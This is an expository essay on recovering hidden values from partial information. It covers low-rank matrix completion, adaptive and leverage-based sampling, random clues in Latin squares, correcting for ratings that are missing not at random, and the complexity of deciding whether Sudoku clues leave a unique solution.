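S(τ) is the average, over random (n − r) × (n − r) matrices with standard normal entries, of the sum of (σ − τ)² over all singular values σ greater than τ. For our matrix the best τ is about 53.5, and the three terms are about 9,975, 14,300 and 1,470, which total roughly 25,750. The first term is the number of degrees of freedom, and the other two are the extra facts that a convex method needs. The formula from simulations is therefore too low for a matrix whose rank is such a small fraction of its size.

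| Goal, for n = 1,000 and r = 5 | Random measurements |
|---|---|
| Identify a given matrix | 9,976 |
| Identify every matrix of rank five | 19,900 |
| Recover a given matrix by minimizing the nuclear norm | about 25,750 |

The last number is the middle of a range. The simplest bound of Amelunxen and colleagues guarantees a 99% chance of failure below about 18,800 measurements and a 99% chance of success above about 32,700. They also give more precise bounds.

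### Random clues in a typical Latin square

Random clues fail to determine a Latin square if they miss all four cells of a single intercalate, the name for a four-cell trade. Kwan, Sah and Sawhney proved that a random Latin square of large order n almost always has close to n²/4 intercalates, in work that includes *Large deviations in random Latin squares* (2021). Kopfová, Kwan and colleagues derive the same count from a general formula for small patterns in *Asymptotic probabilities in random Latin squares* (2026).

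If we reveal each cell with probability p, we miss all four cells of an intercalate with probability (1 − p)⁴. The expected number of missed intercalates is therefore about

(n²/4)(1 − p)⁴.

This falls below one when the share of blank cells, 1 − p, is less than √(2/n). For order 100 that is about 14%, so we need to reveal roughly 86% of the cells, or 8,600, compared with 2,500 well-chosen clues for the easiest square.

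A unique completion requires a clue in every intercalate, but that isn't sufficient, because the clues could still miss a larger trade. The formula of Kopfová and colleagues gives about 5,000 trades of six cells that involve only two rows, two columns or two symbols. With 86% of the cells revealed, the expected number of these that contain no clue is only about 0.04. This suggests that intercalates are the main obstacle among the smallest trades, but the clues could still miss one of the enormous number of larger trades.

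Missed intercalates also disappear without a sharp threshold in the share of blank cells. If we treat the misses as independent, the chance that the known cells hit every intercalate in a square of order 100 is about 5% when 19% of the cells are blank and 95% when 7% are blank. The ratio between these two shares is about 2.8 for every large order, so the transition doesn't narrow in relative terms as the square grows. This fits Friedgut's rule, since a single small pattern can prevent uniqueness.

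An earlier experiment measured how many cells the clues determine, rather than whether they determine all of them. In *Generating Satisfiable Problem Instances*, Achlioptas, Gomes and colleagues (2000) blanked random cells in random Latin squares of orders 30 to 57. As the share of blanks grew, the proportion of cells with the same symbol in every completion dropped suddenly from almost 100% to almost zero. Dividing the number of blanks by n^1.55 lined up the curves for different orders n. The intercalate calculation gives a similar exponent, since it allows about √2 × n^1.5 blanks.

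The two events can still happen at different densities, because a single intercalate (a 2×2 Latin subsquare) containing no clues makes the solution non-unique but leaves only four cells undetermined. The experiment also estimated the determined cells by forward checking, a simple form of propagation, so it may have missed cells that the clues determine only in combination.

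## Choosing which facts to verify

Someone who can choose which facts to look up often needs far fewer than if the facts were picked at random. How many fewer depends on what they know when they choose. A *teacher*, like a puzzle setter, already knows the solution, while a *learner* doesn't but can choose each fact to look up after seeing the earlier answers.

Suppose the claims are again "the river rose above 1 metre", "above 2 metres" and so on, this time up to 1,023. A teacher reveals two claims, the highest true one and the false one just above it. A learner who starts in the middle and halves the range with each answer needs ten questions. Someone who looks up claims in random order needs about 683 lookups on average to reach both of the teacher's claims.

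| Problem | Teacher | Learner | Random order |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,023 river levels | 2 | 10 | about 683 on average |
| A coin in exactly one of 1,000 boxes | 1 | about 500 on average | about 500 on average |
| 10,000 claims with random "same" and "different" links, mean degree 3 | about 542 | about 542 | about 9,980 on average |

With the boxes, a learner does no better than chance, because an empty box gives no hint about which of the other boxes holds the coin. With the linked claims, a learner does as well as a teacher, because the links show where the components are and any claim in a component is as good to check as any other. A learner can never do better than the best teacher, because the answers that settle the problem for the learner are a defining set.

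### Asking where the remaining solutions disagree

A question helps a learner only if the solutions that fit the answers so far differ on it. If they all give the same answer, the learner can already deduce it, and looking it up can only serve as a check. Each question on which they differ rules out at least one solution, so a learner who asks only such questions never needs more than S − 1 of them to choose among S possible solutions.

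The best yes/no question splits the remaining solutions evenly. No question is guaranteed to rule out more than half of them, so with S possible solutions, at least one takes log₂ S questions or more to identify. This minimum is called the *halving bound*. The river levels meet it exactly, since ten halvings reduce 1,024 solutions to one. The bound is also ten for the boxes, but they don't allow an even split because opening a box separates only one solution from all the others.

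If each question has q possible answers, the bound becomes log_q S, so any strategy for a 9 × 9 Sudoku needs at least 23 questions for some grids, while a setter can determine the easiest grids with 17 clues. For a 4 × 4 Sudoku, the bound is five, the same as for a list of cells fixed in advance, although a setter needs only four clues. The learner chooses cells using only the earlier answers, so this choice adds no information to them, unlike the setter's.

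A learner could find the most even split by listing all the remaining solutions and counting how often each symbol appears in each cell, but this is rarely practical. At a billion grids per second, listing every completed 9 × 9 Sudoku would take about 211,000 years. A faster method is to find just two solutions that fit and ask about a cell where they differ. The answer always rules out at least one of the two, but it may rule out few others. A random sample of solutions would better show how evenly each cell splits them, if the learner has a way to draw one.

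### Completing a matrix column by column

A low-rank matrix of real numbers usually has infinitely many completions at the start, so a learner can't count them. Krishnamurthy and Singh (2013), in *Low-Rank Matrix and Tensor Completion via Adaptive Sampling*, go through the columns one at a time instead:

1. Probe a few entries of the column, in randomly chosen rows.
2. If a mixture of the columns already observed in full matches these entries, use the same mixture to fill in the rest.
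3. If no mixture matches, observe the whole column and add it to the collection.

Suppose we have observed the first two columns of the earlier 4 × 4 matrix of rank two, (1, 1, 2, 3) and (2, 1, 3, 4), in full. The third column begins 1, 2, 3. The only mixture that gives 1 and 2 in the top two rows is three times the first column minus the second. It also gives the right third entry, 3 × 2 − 3 = 3, so we fill in the last entry as 3 × 3 − 4 = 5.

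This could fail if a mixture matched every probe but not the rest of the column. Their difference would then be zero in every probed row but not everywhere. Ramazanli and Poczos (2020), in *Optimal Adaptive Matrix Completion*, rule this out by counting zeros. In a generic matrix of rank r, a mixture of columns has at most r − 1 zeros unless it is zero throughout, so r probes are enough.

A generic 1,000 × 1,000 matrix of rank five can be recovered from five full columns (5,000 entries) and five entries in each of the other 995 columns (4,975 entries). The total, 9,975, equals the matrix's number of degrees of freedom. But this method relies on the rank being five. Some linear combination of the five full columns will match any five entries in another column, so five entries per column cannot detect a higher rank. Checking a sixth entry in each of the 995 columns tests the assumption and raises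 the total to 10,970.

For this matrix, we gain nothing by waiting for answers before choosing which entries to check next. Any five columns contain all the patterns, so we could have listed five columns and five or six rows in advance. Krishnamurthy and Singh similarly point out that when a matrix has low incoherence in both its rows and its columns, every entry is about equally informative, so a learner gains little by using earlier answers to choose later entries.

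Now suppose that 996 of the columns are multiples of one another and each of the other four contains a pattern of its own. Each of those four has to be observed in full, because no other column contains its pattern, but someone choosing the entries in advance can't know which four they are. The algorithm finds them with its probes and still needs only 10,970 observations if the patterns are generic.

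Krishnamurthy and Singh (2014), in *On the Power of Adaptivity in Matrix Completion and Approximation*, prove a limit on every scheme that chooses in advance which entries to observe. Even with 300,000 entries, any such scheme has at least about a 25% chance of failing on some rank-five 1,000 × 1,000 matrices in which no row has more than twice the average leverage.

The algorithm therefore drops the usual limit on column leverage, so a pattern may appear in only a few columns. It keeps the limit on row leverage, because a few probes would probably miss a pattern confined to a few rows. No method can drop both limits, because the matrix could then have a single nonzero entry, and finding it could require checking almost every entry.

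For matrices that meet the row condition but aren't generic, the guarantees are much weaker. The 2014 theorem requires about 9,800 probes per column for rank five, the lowest possible row incoherence and a 90% chance of success. This number doesn't grow with the size of the matrix, but it is more than the 1,000 entries in a column. The 2013 theorem requires about 3,000, although its bound grows faster with the rank. In simulations, the algorithm needs fewer probes, and the number grows roughly like r log r. It also recovers matrices with very uneven columns on which a standard method for minimizing the nuclear norm fails.

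### Errors in the probes

When entries are inexact, almost no column matches a mixture perfectly, so Balcan and Zhang (2016), in *Noise-Tolerant Life-Long Matrix Completion via Adaptive Sampling*, accept a match within a tolerance. The algorithm observes too many columns in full if the tolerance is too small, and overlooks real patterns and fills in columns badly if it is too large. Their bound on the error grows with the square root of the noise, so it falls only tenfold when the noise falls a hundredfold.

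In another setting, most columns of the matrix are exact but a few contain only random numbers. The algorithm observes these random columns in full because they look like new patterns, and at the end discards any that no other column has used. This works only if every real pattern appears in at least two columns. In the example with four exceptional columns, the algorithm would discard all four as noise.

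Ramazanli and Poczos adjust the number of probes as they go. If a newly observed column is very different from the earlier ones, they don't increase the number for later columns. In a test on motion-tracking data, this took about 8–12% fewer observations than increasing the number every time, with no significant change in the error.

### Sampling by leverage

We can also sample entries at random, favouring the important rows and columns, instead of deciding column by column. In *Completing Any Low-rank Matrix, Provably*, Chen, Bhojanapalli and colleagues (2013) make the probability of observing an entry proportional to the sum of its row and column leverages, with the two leverages normalized to have the same average. On the order of nr log² n entries are then enough to recover *any* n × n matrix of rank r by minimizing the nuclear norm. The matrix no longer has to be incoherent, which fits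 a remark by Cai and Wei (2018), in *Exploiting the structure effectively and efficiently in low rank matrix recovery*, that the incoherence assumption is closely tied to uniform sampling.

The first row and last column hold all the leverage in a 1,000 × 1,000 matrix whose only nonzero entry is a 1 in the top right corner. Their 1,999 entries determine the matrix, which has 1,999 degrees of freedom.

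Leverages depend on the patterns of the complete matrix, which we are trying to find, so Chen and colleagues estimate them first. They choose part of their sample of entries uniformly at random, set the unknown entries to zero and compute the leverages of the best rank-r approximation. They then use these estimates to choose the rest of the sample.

They tested this on 500 × 500 matrices of rank five, multiplying row i and column i by i^(−α). A larger α concentrates the matrix in fewer rows and columns. Sampling by the true leverages required roughly 10n ln n entries, or about 31,000 of the 250,000, for every α they tried. The two-stage method needed almost the same number for α up to 0.7. Uniform sampling also did well for small α but needed many more entries once α passed about 0.6. The two-stage method worked best when it drew about two-thirds of its entries in the first stage, but choosing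 even the last 10% by estimated leverage helped noticeably.

*MC²* (Eftekhari, Wakin and Ward, 2016) proves that a version of this method can need substantially fewer entries than uniform sampling if the matrix is moderately uneven and its strongest pattern is not too much stronger than its weakest. The method works because roughly estimating the few largest leverages takes fewer entries than completing the matrix, and the uniform sample already covers the less important rows and columns. It can't help with a matrix that has a single nonzero entry, because the first stage will usually find only zeros.

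If only the columns have uneven leverage, the first stage can find that leverage exactly. Chen and colleagues observe a few randomly chosen rows in full. Once these rows contain all the patterns, they determine the leverage of every column.

### Searching for the boundary between two labels

A link between two items often indicates only that they are similar, so their labels can differ. Two linked photographs, for example, may usually show the same kind of animal but sometimes show different kinds. Checking one label per component is then not enough, because a component can contain both labels. A learner has to find the *boundary*, which is the set of items linked to an item with the other label.

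*S²* (Dasarathy, Nowak and Zhu, 2015) searches for links between items with different labels by repeated halving. It queries the labels of random items until it has found both labels. It then takes the shortest path between two items with different labels and queries the item in the middle. Whenever it finds two linked items with different labels, it removes that link and continues with the shortest remaining path between opposite labels. When no such path remains, it returns to random items.

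Suppose 10,000 items form a 100 × 100 grid, with "yes" in the left half and "no" in the right. The algorithm needs about three random questions to find an item with each label, and about seven more to find two neighbors with different labels. After it removes the link between them, the shortest path between opposite labels runs through the next row, so two more questions locate the boundary there. The algorithm follows the boundary through all 100 rows and finishes after about 210 questions. Any algorithm would need at least 200, because it has to check all 200 items on the boundary to establish where the boundary runs.

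The reduction in questions depends on the boundary being short and its parts being close together. If the labels alternate like the squares of a chessboard, every item is on the boundary and the learner must ask about all 10,000. Dasarathy and colleagues mention earlier work showing that choosing questions based on earlier answers doesn't help when an adversary assigns the labels.

A small cluster of "no" items inside the "yes" half can also stay hidden until a question lands in it or on a path that crosses it. If the cluster contains 1% of the items, 300 random questions miss it about 5% of the time. Unlike a unique completion, the result after 210 questions therefore relies on a guess that no such cluster exists.

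A single wrong answer can also send the search to the wrong half of a path. Dasarathy and colleagues suggest asking each question several times and taking the majority answer. If 10% of the answers are wrong, their formula gives about 39 repetitions of each question to keep the added risk of failure below 5% on a graph of 10,000 items. The 210 questions then become about 8,200. The repetitions must also be independent, since asking someone again doesn't help if they make the same mistake every time.

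## When the facts that can be checked are not a random sample

So far, the anchors have been chosen either at random or deliberately. But people often have to use whatever values are available, and these can differ systematically from the rest. Film ratings are the standard example, because people mostly watch and rate films they expect to like.

Suppose 50 people would give a film five stars and another 50 would give it one star, so the true average is 3. If 80% of the fans rate it but only 10% of the others do, the site receives 40 fives and five ones, with an average of 4.56. A million people who behaved the same way would produce the same average, so a larger sample doesn't correct the error.

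### Three ways for values to be missing

Values are *missing completely at random* if every entry has the same chance of being observed, whatever its value. The guarantees for matrix entries sampled uniformly at random assume this.

*Missing at random* is a weaker condition, despite its name. The chance of observing an entry may depend on information we have, but not on the entry's value once we account for that information. For example, if women rate films more often than men, we can average each group's ratings separately and then combine the averages. This works if, within each group, whether someone rates a film doesn't depend on how much they like it.

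Values are *missing not at random* if the chance of observing them depends on the values themselves or on something unseen that affects them, as with the fans. *Synthetic Nearest Neighbors* (Agarwal, Dahleh and colleagues, 2026) points out that many papers on matrix completion don't clearly separate this case from the previous one.

How much harm a non-random sample does depends on whether every entry has some chance of being observed. If so, we can correct the distortion as long as we know those chances. If some entries have no chance of being observed, we can recover them only by using the constraints.

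### Weighting the observed entries

The chance of observing an entry is its *propensity*. *Inverse-propensity weighting* weights each observed value by 1 divided by its propensity. In the example, each fan who responds counts as 1/0.8 = 1.25 people, and each other respondent counts as 1/0.1 = 10. The 40 ratings of 5 then represent 50 people, the five ratings of 1 also represent 50, and the average is 3 again.

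Schnabel, Swaminathan and colleagues (2016), in *Recommendations as Treatments*, use these weights to measure how accurate a set of predicted ratings is. If δ is the error of one prediction and the table has N entries, the estimated average error is

(1/N) × the sum of δ/P over the observed entries.

An entry observed with probability P contributes δ/P if it is observed and nothing otherwise, so its average contribution is δ. As long as no propensity is zero, the estimate is therefore right on average, even if the observations depend on one another. One can also fit a low-rank matrix by minimizing this weighted error.

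To test the estimate, Schnabel and colleagues needed a table with no gaps, so they filled in the missing entries in MovieLens, a collection of film ratings. They then revealed about 5% of the entries, making four- and five-star ratings 64 times as likely to appear as one-star ratings. They compared two sets of predictions, each correct except for the same number of ratings wrongly predicted as five stars. The true values of those ratings were one star in the first set and four stars in the second.

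| Predictions | True average error | Unweighted estimate | Weighted estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Some ones predicted as fives | 0.102 | 0.011 | 0.102 |
| Some fours predicted as fives | 0.026 | 0.173 | 0.026 |

Without weights, the worse predictions look about 16 times better than the others because the sample contains so few of the facts they get wrong.

The weights make the estimate more variable. In the first example, the number of responses from people who dislike the film typically varies by about two, and each response stands for ten people. Wrong propensities also bias the result. If we wrongly assumed that 20% of these people respond, their five ratings would stand for only 25 people, and the average would be 3.67.

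### Where the propensities come from

The propensities (each entry's probability of being observed) are known when an advertising system picks ads at random with probabilities it sets itself, but they must be estimated when people choose what to rate.

With a small random sample, researchers can estimate how likely a rating of each value is to be observed, which is called its propensity. Suppose the sample shows that half of all people would give a film one star. Of every 100 people, 45 rate the film on the site, and five of those give it one star. By Bayes' rule, the propensity of a one-star rating is (5/45) × 0.45 / 0.5 = 10%. Without a random sample, researchers can predict who responds from known characteristics such as age and location, but this misses any influence that nobody recorded.

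Schnabel and colleagues tried both approaches on two real data sets. The first had more than 300,000 ratings of songs that Yahoo users had chosen themselves. For the test set, 5,400 users each rated ten randomly chosen songs. Judging the effect of selection requires a random test set, and *Collaborative Filtering and the Missing at Random Assumption* (2012) describes how Yahoo's radio service helped to collect this one in 2006. Weighting reduced the mean squared error from 1.891 to 0.989. In the second data set, 290 people rated coats in an online shop, and weighting reduced the error from 1.202 to 1.093.

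The much larger gain for songs may be partly due to extra information. Schnabel and colleagues estimated the propensities for songs using 5% of the random ratings, about 2,700, which the unweighted method did not use. For coats, they used only characteristics of the customers and the coats.

*Missing Not at Random in Matrix Completion* (Ma and Chen, 2019) estimates propensities, the probabilities that each entry is observed, without a random sample or personal characteristics. It uses a complete table with 1 for each observed entry and 0 for each missing one. If groups of people tend to rate the same groups of films, the matrix of propensities has roughly low rank, and a nuclear-norm method can estimate it by smoothing the zeros and ones. Ma and Chen prove that the estimates approach the true propensities as the table grows, if entries are observed independently and the propensities stay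 above a fixed positive level.

In practice the results were mixed. On the coat data, these propensities reduced the mean squared error of Soft-Impute, a standard nuclear-norm method, from 1.064 to 0.998. The error barely changed for three other methods and rose for two, in one case from 1.168 to 1.471.

### Treating the gaps as evidence

Newer work tries to use the gaps for more than calculating weights. *Noisy Matrix Completion under Informative Missingness* (Chen, Niu and colleagues, 2026) uses one low-rank model for the ratings and another for the gaps, and the two models share some patterns. A taste for horror films, for example, affects both which films someone rates and how highly. Other patterns can belong to only one model. A film's photography may affect only its rating, while its availability on a streaming service may affect only whether someone rates it.

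On about 98,000 MovieLens ratings, which fill 9% of the table, the joint model's error was more than 0.02 stars lower than that of five other methods in all five tests. Inverse-propensity weighting did worse than Soft-Impute, which does not account for why ratings are missing. When most propensities are close to zero, a small error in one of them can greatly change its weight.

The test set in this comparison again contained only ratings that users had chosen to give. The joint model predicted these ratings better, but the comparison did not test how well it predicts ratings of films people avoid.

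Another method combines weights with predictions for the missing entries. This *doubly robust* estimate approaches the right answer if either the propensities or the predictions are correct. But as *PUID* (2026) explains, propensities that leave out a hidden influence are wrong, and the same influence could make the predictions wrong too.

One can instead assume a limit on how wrong the propensities are. *Addressing Correlated Latent Exogenous Variables in Debiased Recommender Systems* (2025) describes a method that trains a model against the worst propensities within such a limit. In the film example, if the 10% propensity could be wrong by a factor of two in either direction, the five one-star ratings represent between 25 and 100 people, so the average could be anywhere from 2.33 to 3.67.

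### Filling in a block that nobody has observed

If people who dislike the film never rate it, the site receives only fives, no matter how many people dislike it. Their propensity to rate it is zero, so there are no ratings from them to weight. Sometimes the missing value doesn't exist. Ma and Chen give the example of a medical test for women in a man's record. In other cases the value exists but can't be observed, like the right answer to a question that people cannot check.

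A low-rank matrix can still determine such values. Suppose we divide it into four blocks and never observe D:

```
A  B
C  D
```

The top rows might represent critics and the bottom rows ordinary viewers, with famous films in the left columns and obscure ones in the right. Critics rate every film, but ordinary viewers rate only the famous ones.

Suppose the whole matrix has rank r and A alone already has rank r. The left-hand columns then contain all the patterns there are, so every right-hand column is a mixture of them. If we write the weights of these mixtures into a matrix X, then

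B = AX and D = CX.

The first equation involves only observed blocks and X, so we can solve it for X and use the result in the second. If A has an inverse, this gives D = CA⁻¹B. Otherwise we can use the *pseudoinverse* A⁺, which exists for every matrix and satisfies AA⁺A = A. The rows of C are mixtures of the rows of A, so C = YA for some matrix Y, and

CA⁺B = YAA⁺AX = YAX = CX = D.

If a rank-one matrix has rows (1, 2) and (3, ?), then A = 1, B = 2 and C = 3, so the missing entry is D = 3 × 1 × 2 = 6.

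Agarwal and colleagues adapt this idea to noisy data. For each missing entry, they look for rows with a known value in its column and columns with a known value in its row. All the entries where these rows and columns cross must also be known. They remove this block's weakest patterns, which are mostly noise, and then apply the formula. The missing entry itself may have a propensity of zero, and the observations needn't be independent.

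In a favourable layout, this guarantee requires roughly r/δ² times as many observations as uniform sampling, where r is the rank and δ is the permitted error. For rank five and an error of 0.1, that is 500 times as many, ignoring constants and logarithms. But the guarantee bounds the error in each entry, not just the average error.

The patterns must also be strong enough in A. If A is 0.1, B is 2 and C is 3, then D is 60. Measuring A as 0.11 instead changes D to about 54.5.

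### When the unseen block adds a pattern

If the 2 × 2 matrix can have rank two, D can be any number. We can write it as 6 + t and split the matrix into two parts:

```
1    2         1  2       0  0
3  6 + t   =   3  6   +   0  t
```

The second part is zero in all three observed blocks, so they contain no information about t.

The same thing happens with larger blocks. Let E = D − CA⁺B be the difference between the true block and the one the formula gives. If B and C contain no patterns that A lacks, we can subtract mixtures of A's rows and columns until only A and E remain. This doesn't change the rank, so

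rank of the whole matrix = rank of A + rank of E.

*Uniqueness of Low Rank Matrix Completion and Schur Complement* (Wang, 2022) proves that D has a unique completion exactly when A has the full rank r. If A falls short by k and neither B nor C adds a new pattern, E can be any matrix of rank k. If B or C does add one, D still isn't unique. For example, the matrix with rows (0, 1) and (1, ?) has rank two whatever the missing number is.

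Easy cases determine hard ones only if the hard ones depend on no additional factors. Suppose we have ratings only for famous films, which are all in the viewers' own language, while many obscure films have subtitles. A viewer's dislike of subtitles then affects none of the ratings we have, and more ratings of famous films would not reveal it.

Intermediate cases can sometimes help determine the missing entries. Suppose younger pupils answer easy and medium questions, while older pupils answer medium and hard ones. By Wang's theorem, the observed scores in a table of rank r determine both groups' missing scores if and only if each group's scores on the medium questions have rank r. Wang extends this to longer chains of overlapping blocks, where every overlap must have rank r. If the hard questions require a skill that none of the medium ones do, this condition fails and some missing scores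 remain undetermined.

### Whether the observed data can test this

Some new patterns are visible in the observed blocks. Suppose two critics always agree about famous films but rate an obscure film 2 and 4. Scaling or adding equal pairs only gives more equal pairs, so the ratings (2, 4) must involve a second pattern. The closest equal pair is (3, 3), and the remainder, (−1, 1), accounts for 10% of the squared length of (2, 4).

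*Synthetic Interventions* (2020) and *Network Synthetic Interventions* (2022) give tests of this kind for noisy data. The tests measure how far the patterns in new columns lie outside those in the old ones. *Network Synthetic Interventions* notes that its version still needs a formal analysis.

These tests can't detect a pattern that appears only in D. If the critics don't mind subtitles, their ratings look the same as they would if subtitles affected nobody. In the 2 × 2 example, the critic's row and the left-hand column both have rank one, whatever t is.

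More generally, the observed blocks give a lower limit on the rank of the whole matrix, equal to the rank of the top half plus the rank of the left half minus the rank of A (*Minimal Rank Completions for Overlapping Blocks*, 2021). If this limit exceeds r, the assumption of rank r is false. But a limit of r doesn't confirm the assumption, because D can raise the rank much further. *Analytical formulas for calculating the extremal ranks of the matrix-valued function* (2013) gives the upper limit. If a 100 × 100 matrix is split into four 50 × 50 blocks, and A, the top half and the left half all have rank 5, the rank of the whole matrix can be anything from 5 to 55.

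Similarly, the data we have may not be enough to test an assumption about why other values are missing. In the film example, 55 of the 100 people gave no rating. Their missing ratings were ten fives and 45 ones, but the other 45 people's ratings would look the same if the missing ones were 49 fives and six ones, roughly the same mix as the ratings we have. *Graphical Models for Processing Missing Data* (2018) shows that when only one variable is partly observed, no data can refute the claim that its values are missing completely at random.

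With more variables, some assumptions become testable. If each of two yes/no answers can be missing, there are nine possible observations for each person: four with both answers, four with one and one with neither. Their proportions have eight degrees of freedom, since they add up to 100%. *On Testability and Goodness of Fit Tests in Missing Data Models* (2022) discusses models of this situation with only seven parameters, so some data must contradict them. But passing such a test doesn't prove that a model is right. *On Ignorability Beyond Missing at Random* (2026) notes that a process violating one broad condition on missingness can produce exactly the same observed data as one that satisfies it, so no test on those data can tell the two apart.

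Checking even a few randomly chosen entries of D is a much better test. If a new pattern changes 10% of the entries in D, 30 random checks have about a 96% chance of finding at least one changed entry. If nobody can check any entry there, only knowledge of the subject can support the claim that D adds no new pattern.

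## How hard it is to decide whether the clues suffice

Even when all the constraints and anchors are correct, it can be hard to tell whether they leave only one solution. Someone with a partly filled Sudoku may want to find a solution, find a second one, prove that there is no second one, or find the fewest extra clues that would make the solution unique. Computer scientists compare these tasks by how the work grows with the size of the puzzle, using generalized Sudoku, which has n² rows, n² columns, n² digits and n × n blocks. A method counts as fast if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of n.

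A yes/no question is in *NP* if every yes has a short proof that one can check quickly. For example, a completed grid proves that a puzzle has a solution. The question is in *coNP* if every no has such a proof, such as a second completed grid when the question is whether a solution is unique. A question at the *second level of the polynomial hierarchy* asks whether there is an X such that every Y passes some quick test. The hardest questions in each class are called *complete* for it. It is widely believed, but not proven, that some NP questions have no fast method (P ≠ NP). If that is true, none of the complete questions has a fast method.

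| Question about a generalized Sudoku | Short proof of a yes | Complete for |
|---|---|---|
| Does it have a solution? | A completed grid | NP |
| Given one solution, is there another? | A second grid | NP |
| Given one solution, is it the only one? | None known in general | coNP |
| Can k more clues make the solution unique? | None known in general | Second level |

### Why a known solution doesn't help

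Yato and Seta (2003), in *Complexity and Completeness of Finding Another Solution and Its Application to Puzzles*, study the task in the second row, which they call the *another solution problem*. Having one completed grid doesn't necessarily make it easier to find a second, because we can add an obvious solution to any problem without learning anything about its other solutions.

Suppose we have some yes/no claims with complicated constraints, and we can't tell whether any assignment satisfies them. We add one more claim, z. If z is true, the original constraints no longer apply, but all the other claims must be true. If z is false, the original constraints apply. Making every claim true solves the new problem. There is a second solution exactly when the original problem has a solution, so a fast way to find second solutions would also solve the original problem. Hatami and Maserrat use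 this construction for logical formulas in *On the Computational Complexity of Defining Sets*.

Yato and Seta prove that, given one completed grid of a generalized Sudoku, deciding whether another exists is NP-complete. They translate other problems into Sudoku so that each solution of the original corresponds to exactly one completed grid, and either can be quickly converted into the other. A known solution of the original problem therefore gives a completed grid, and finding another grid is as hard as finding another solution of the original. *ASP-Completeness Proofs of Puzzles Using the T-Metacell Framework* (2025) notes that for problems of this kind, deciding whether there is another solution remains NP-complete for any fixed number of given solutions.

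Charles Colbourn, Marlene Colbourn and Douglas Stinson had already proved a similar result for Latin squares. As Harary, Slany and Verbitsky (2005), in *On the Computational Complexity of the Forcing Chromatic Number*, describe it, deciding whether a partly filled square has exactly one completion is coNP-hard, meaning at least as hard as every question in coNP. It is coNP-complete if one completion is already known. (They call any set of clues with a unique completion "critical", even if some of its clues are redundant.)

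### Why the fewest clues are harder still

Demaine, Ma and colleagues (2016), in *The Fewest Clues Problem*, ask whether adding at most k clues to a puzzle can leave exactly one solution. Written out in full, the question is:

*Is there* a set of at most k clues, and a solution that fits it, such that *every* other way to fill in the grid breaks a rule or contradicts a clue?

If k clues suffice, someone can show us the clues and the solution, but we still have to rule out every other grid, which is coNP-complete. Proving that k clues don't suffice requires a second solution for every possible set of k clues. The hitting-set search for 16-clue Sudokus faced this difficulty on billions of grids. Demaine and colleagues prove that deciding whether k clues suffice is complete for the second level of the polynomial hierarchy, for both generalized Sudoku and Latin squares.

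The problem is easier when uniqueness is easy to check. With "not both" links, for example, we can set each open claim to true and then to false, and quickly check whether any solution remains. Finding the fewest anchors is then only NP-complete. Suppose five claims, A to E, have "not both" links between A and B, A and C, B and C, C and D, and D and E. If C and E are true, the other three must be false, so two anchors can be enough, but one never is. In general, finding the fewest anchors means finding the smallest group of claims such that no two are linked and every claim outside the group is linked to one inside it, which is a well-known NP-complete problem on graphs.

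A problem that is easy to solve can also have a very hard fewest-clues version. Demaine and colleagues give an example that again adds a claim z to a set of constraints, but here the constraints apply only if z is true. Finding a solution is trivial because we can set z to false and give the other claims any values. But setting z to false leaves every other claim open, so a small set of anchors has to make z true and then determine a solution of the original constraints.

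In graph colouring, where linked dots must have different colours, the problem becomes hard at three colours. If a graph has at least one link and can be coloured with two colours, the minimum is one anchor per component, as with "different" links between yes/no claims. Harary and colleagues show that with three colours, it is coNP-hard to tell whether two anchors can be enough, even when three are known to be enough.

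In the problem Demaine and colleagues study, the puzzle setter starts from a partly filled grid and may choose any of its solutions. In another version, the setter has already chosen the full grid, and Eppstein and Zhang leave the complexity of this version open for Sudoku. Hatami and Maserrat prove that both versions are complete for the second level of the polynomial hierarchy for logical formulas and graph colourings.

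It is also unknown whether every NP-complete problem has a fewest-clues version this hard. Nagao and Sekiguchi (2025) give a sufficient condition in *Meta Theorem for Hardness on FCP-Problem*. It requires a translation from a problem whose fewest-clues version is already known to be this hard, with solutions matched one to one. Each symbol in the new solution must either be fixed in advance or reveal exactly one symbol of the old solution. A clue in one problem can then replace a clue in the other, so the number of clues needed stays the same. They use this condition to show that the fewest-clues versions of four more pencil puzzles are this hard.

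### Low-rank completion with badly placed entries

Completing a matrix can be as hard as colouring a graph. Suppose we give each dot in a graph a vector of length one and require linked dots to have perpendicular vectors. The table of inner products then has 1s on its diagonal and 0s for linked pairs, and the other entries are unknown. If A is linked to B and B to C, the table is

```
1  0  ?
0  1  0
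?  0  1
```

Setting the missing value to 1 gives a matrix of rank two, which corresponds to giving A and C one colour and B another. Similarly, any colouring with k colours gives a completion of rank at most k, because we can assign each colour its own axis.

A low-rank completion also limits the number of colours. If the vectors have d coordinates, we can label each dot with the signs of its vector's coordinates (positive, negative or zero), which gives at most 3ᵈ labels. Two vectors with the same label have a positive inner product, so they can't be perpendicular. Joined dots have perpendicular vectors, so they get different labels, and the labels are a valid colouring.

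The gap between d and 3ᵈ is too wide for this argument alone to prove NP-hardness. Chawin and Haviv (2025), in *New Hardness Results for Low-Rank Matrix Completion*, therefore first transform the graph into one that needs only about the logarithm of the original number of colours. They consider tables whose known entries lie between −1 and 1 and have a positive semidefinite completion of rank d. For large enough d, it is NP-hard to find a positive semidefinite matrix that matches these entries to within ε, where ε can be as large as 1/7. This remains true even if the rank may exceed d by a factor on the order of

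1/(ε² log(1/ε)).

So even allowing 100 times the true rank doesn't make the problem easy if the tolerance is small enough. An earlier NP-hardness result, from 2014, covered only factors below two and much smaller errors. According to Chawin and Haviv, 1996 work by René Peeters implies that when the known entries must be matched exactly, it is NP-hard to decide even whether a table has a completion of rank at most three.

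These results don't contradict the theorems about recovery from random entries. Chawin and Haviv point to the placement of the known entries as the difference. In the colouring example, the known entries show which dots are linked but not which ones share a colour. A random sample of the completed table would include some of the missing entries, such as the 1 for A and C, which shows that these two have the same colour. Incoherence doesn't explain the difference, because the hard tables have completions with μ = 1, the best possible value. A lack of data alone doesn't explain it either, since earlier hardness results hold even when a fixed share of the entries is known.

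Chawin and Haviv add that in most applications nobody can choose the known entries at random. But some nonrandom patterns of known entries are also easy, such as a frame, which lets us fill in a generic matrix of rank two one entry at a time. NP-hardness means only that no fast method works for every table, unless P = NP.

### Loops of rods on a line

James Saxe proved in 1979 that locating points from some of their distances is NP-hard, even on a line. According to *Euclidean Embedding of Rigid Graphs*, the proof for the line uses the problem of dividing a set of numbers into two groups with equal sums. If we join rods of lengths 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 and 7 into a loop and lay it flat along a line, each rod points left or right, and the loop closes only if the rods pointing each way have the same total length. These distances allow two different arrangements, because 4 + 7 = 1 + 2 + 3 + 5 and 1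 + 3 + 7 = 2 + 4 + 5. No known fast method always finds such a division when there are many rods.

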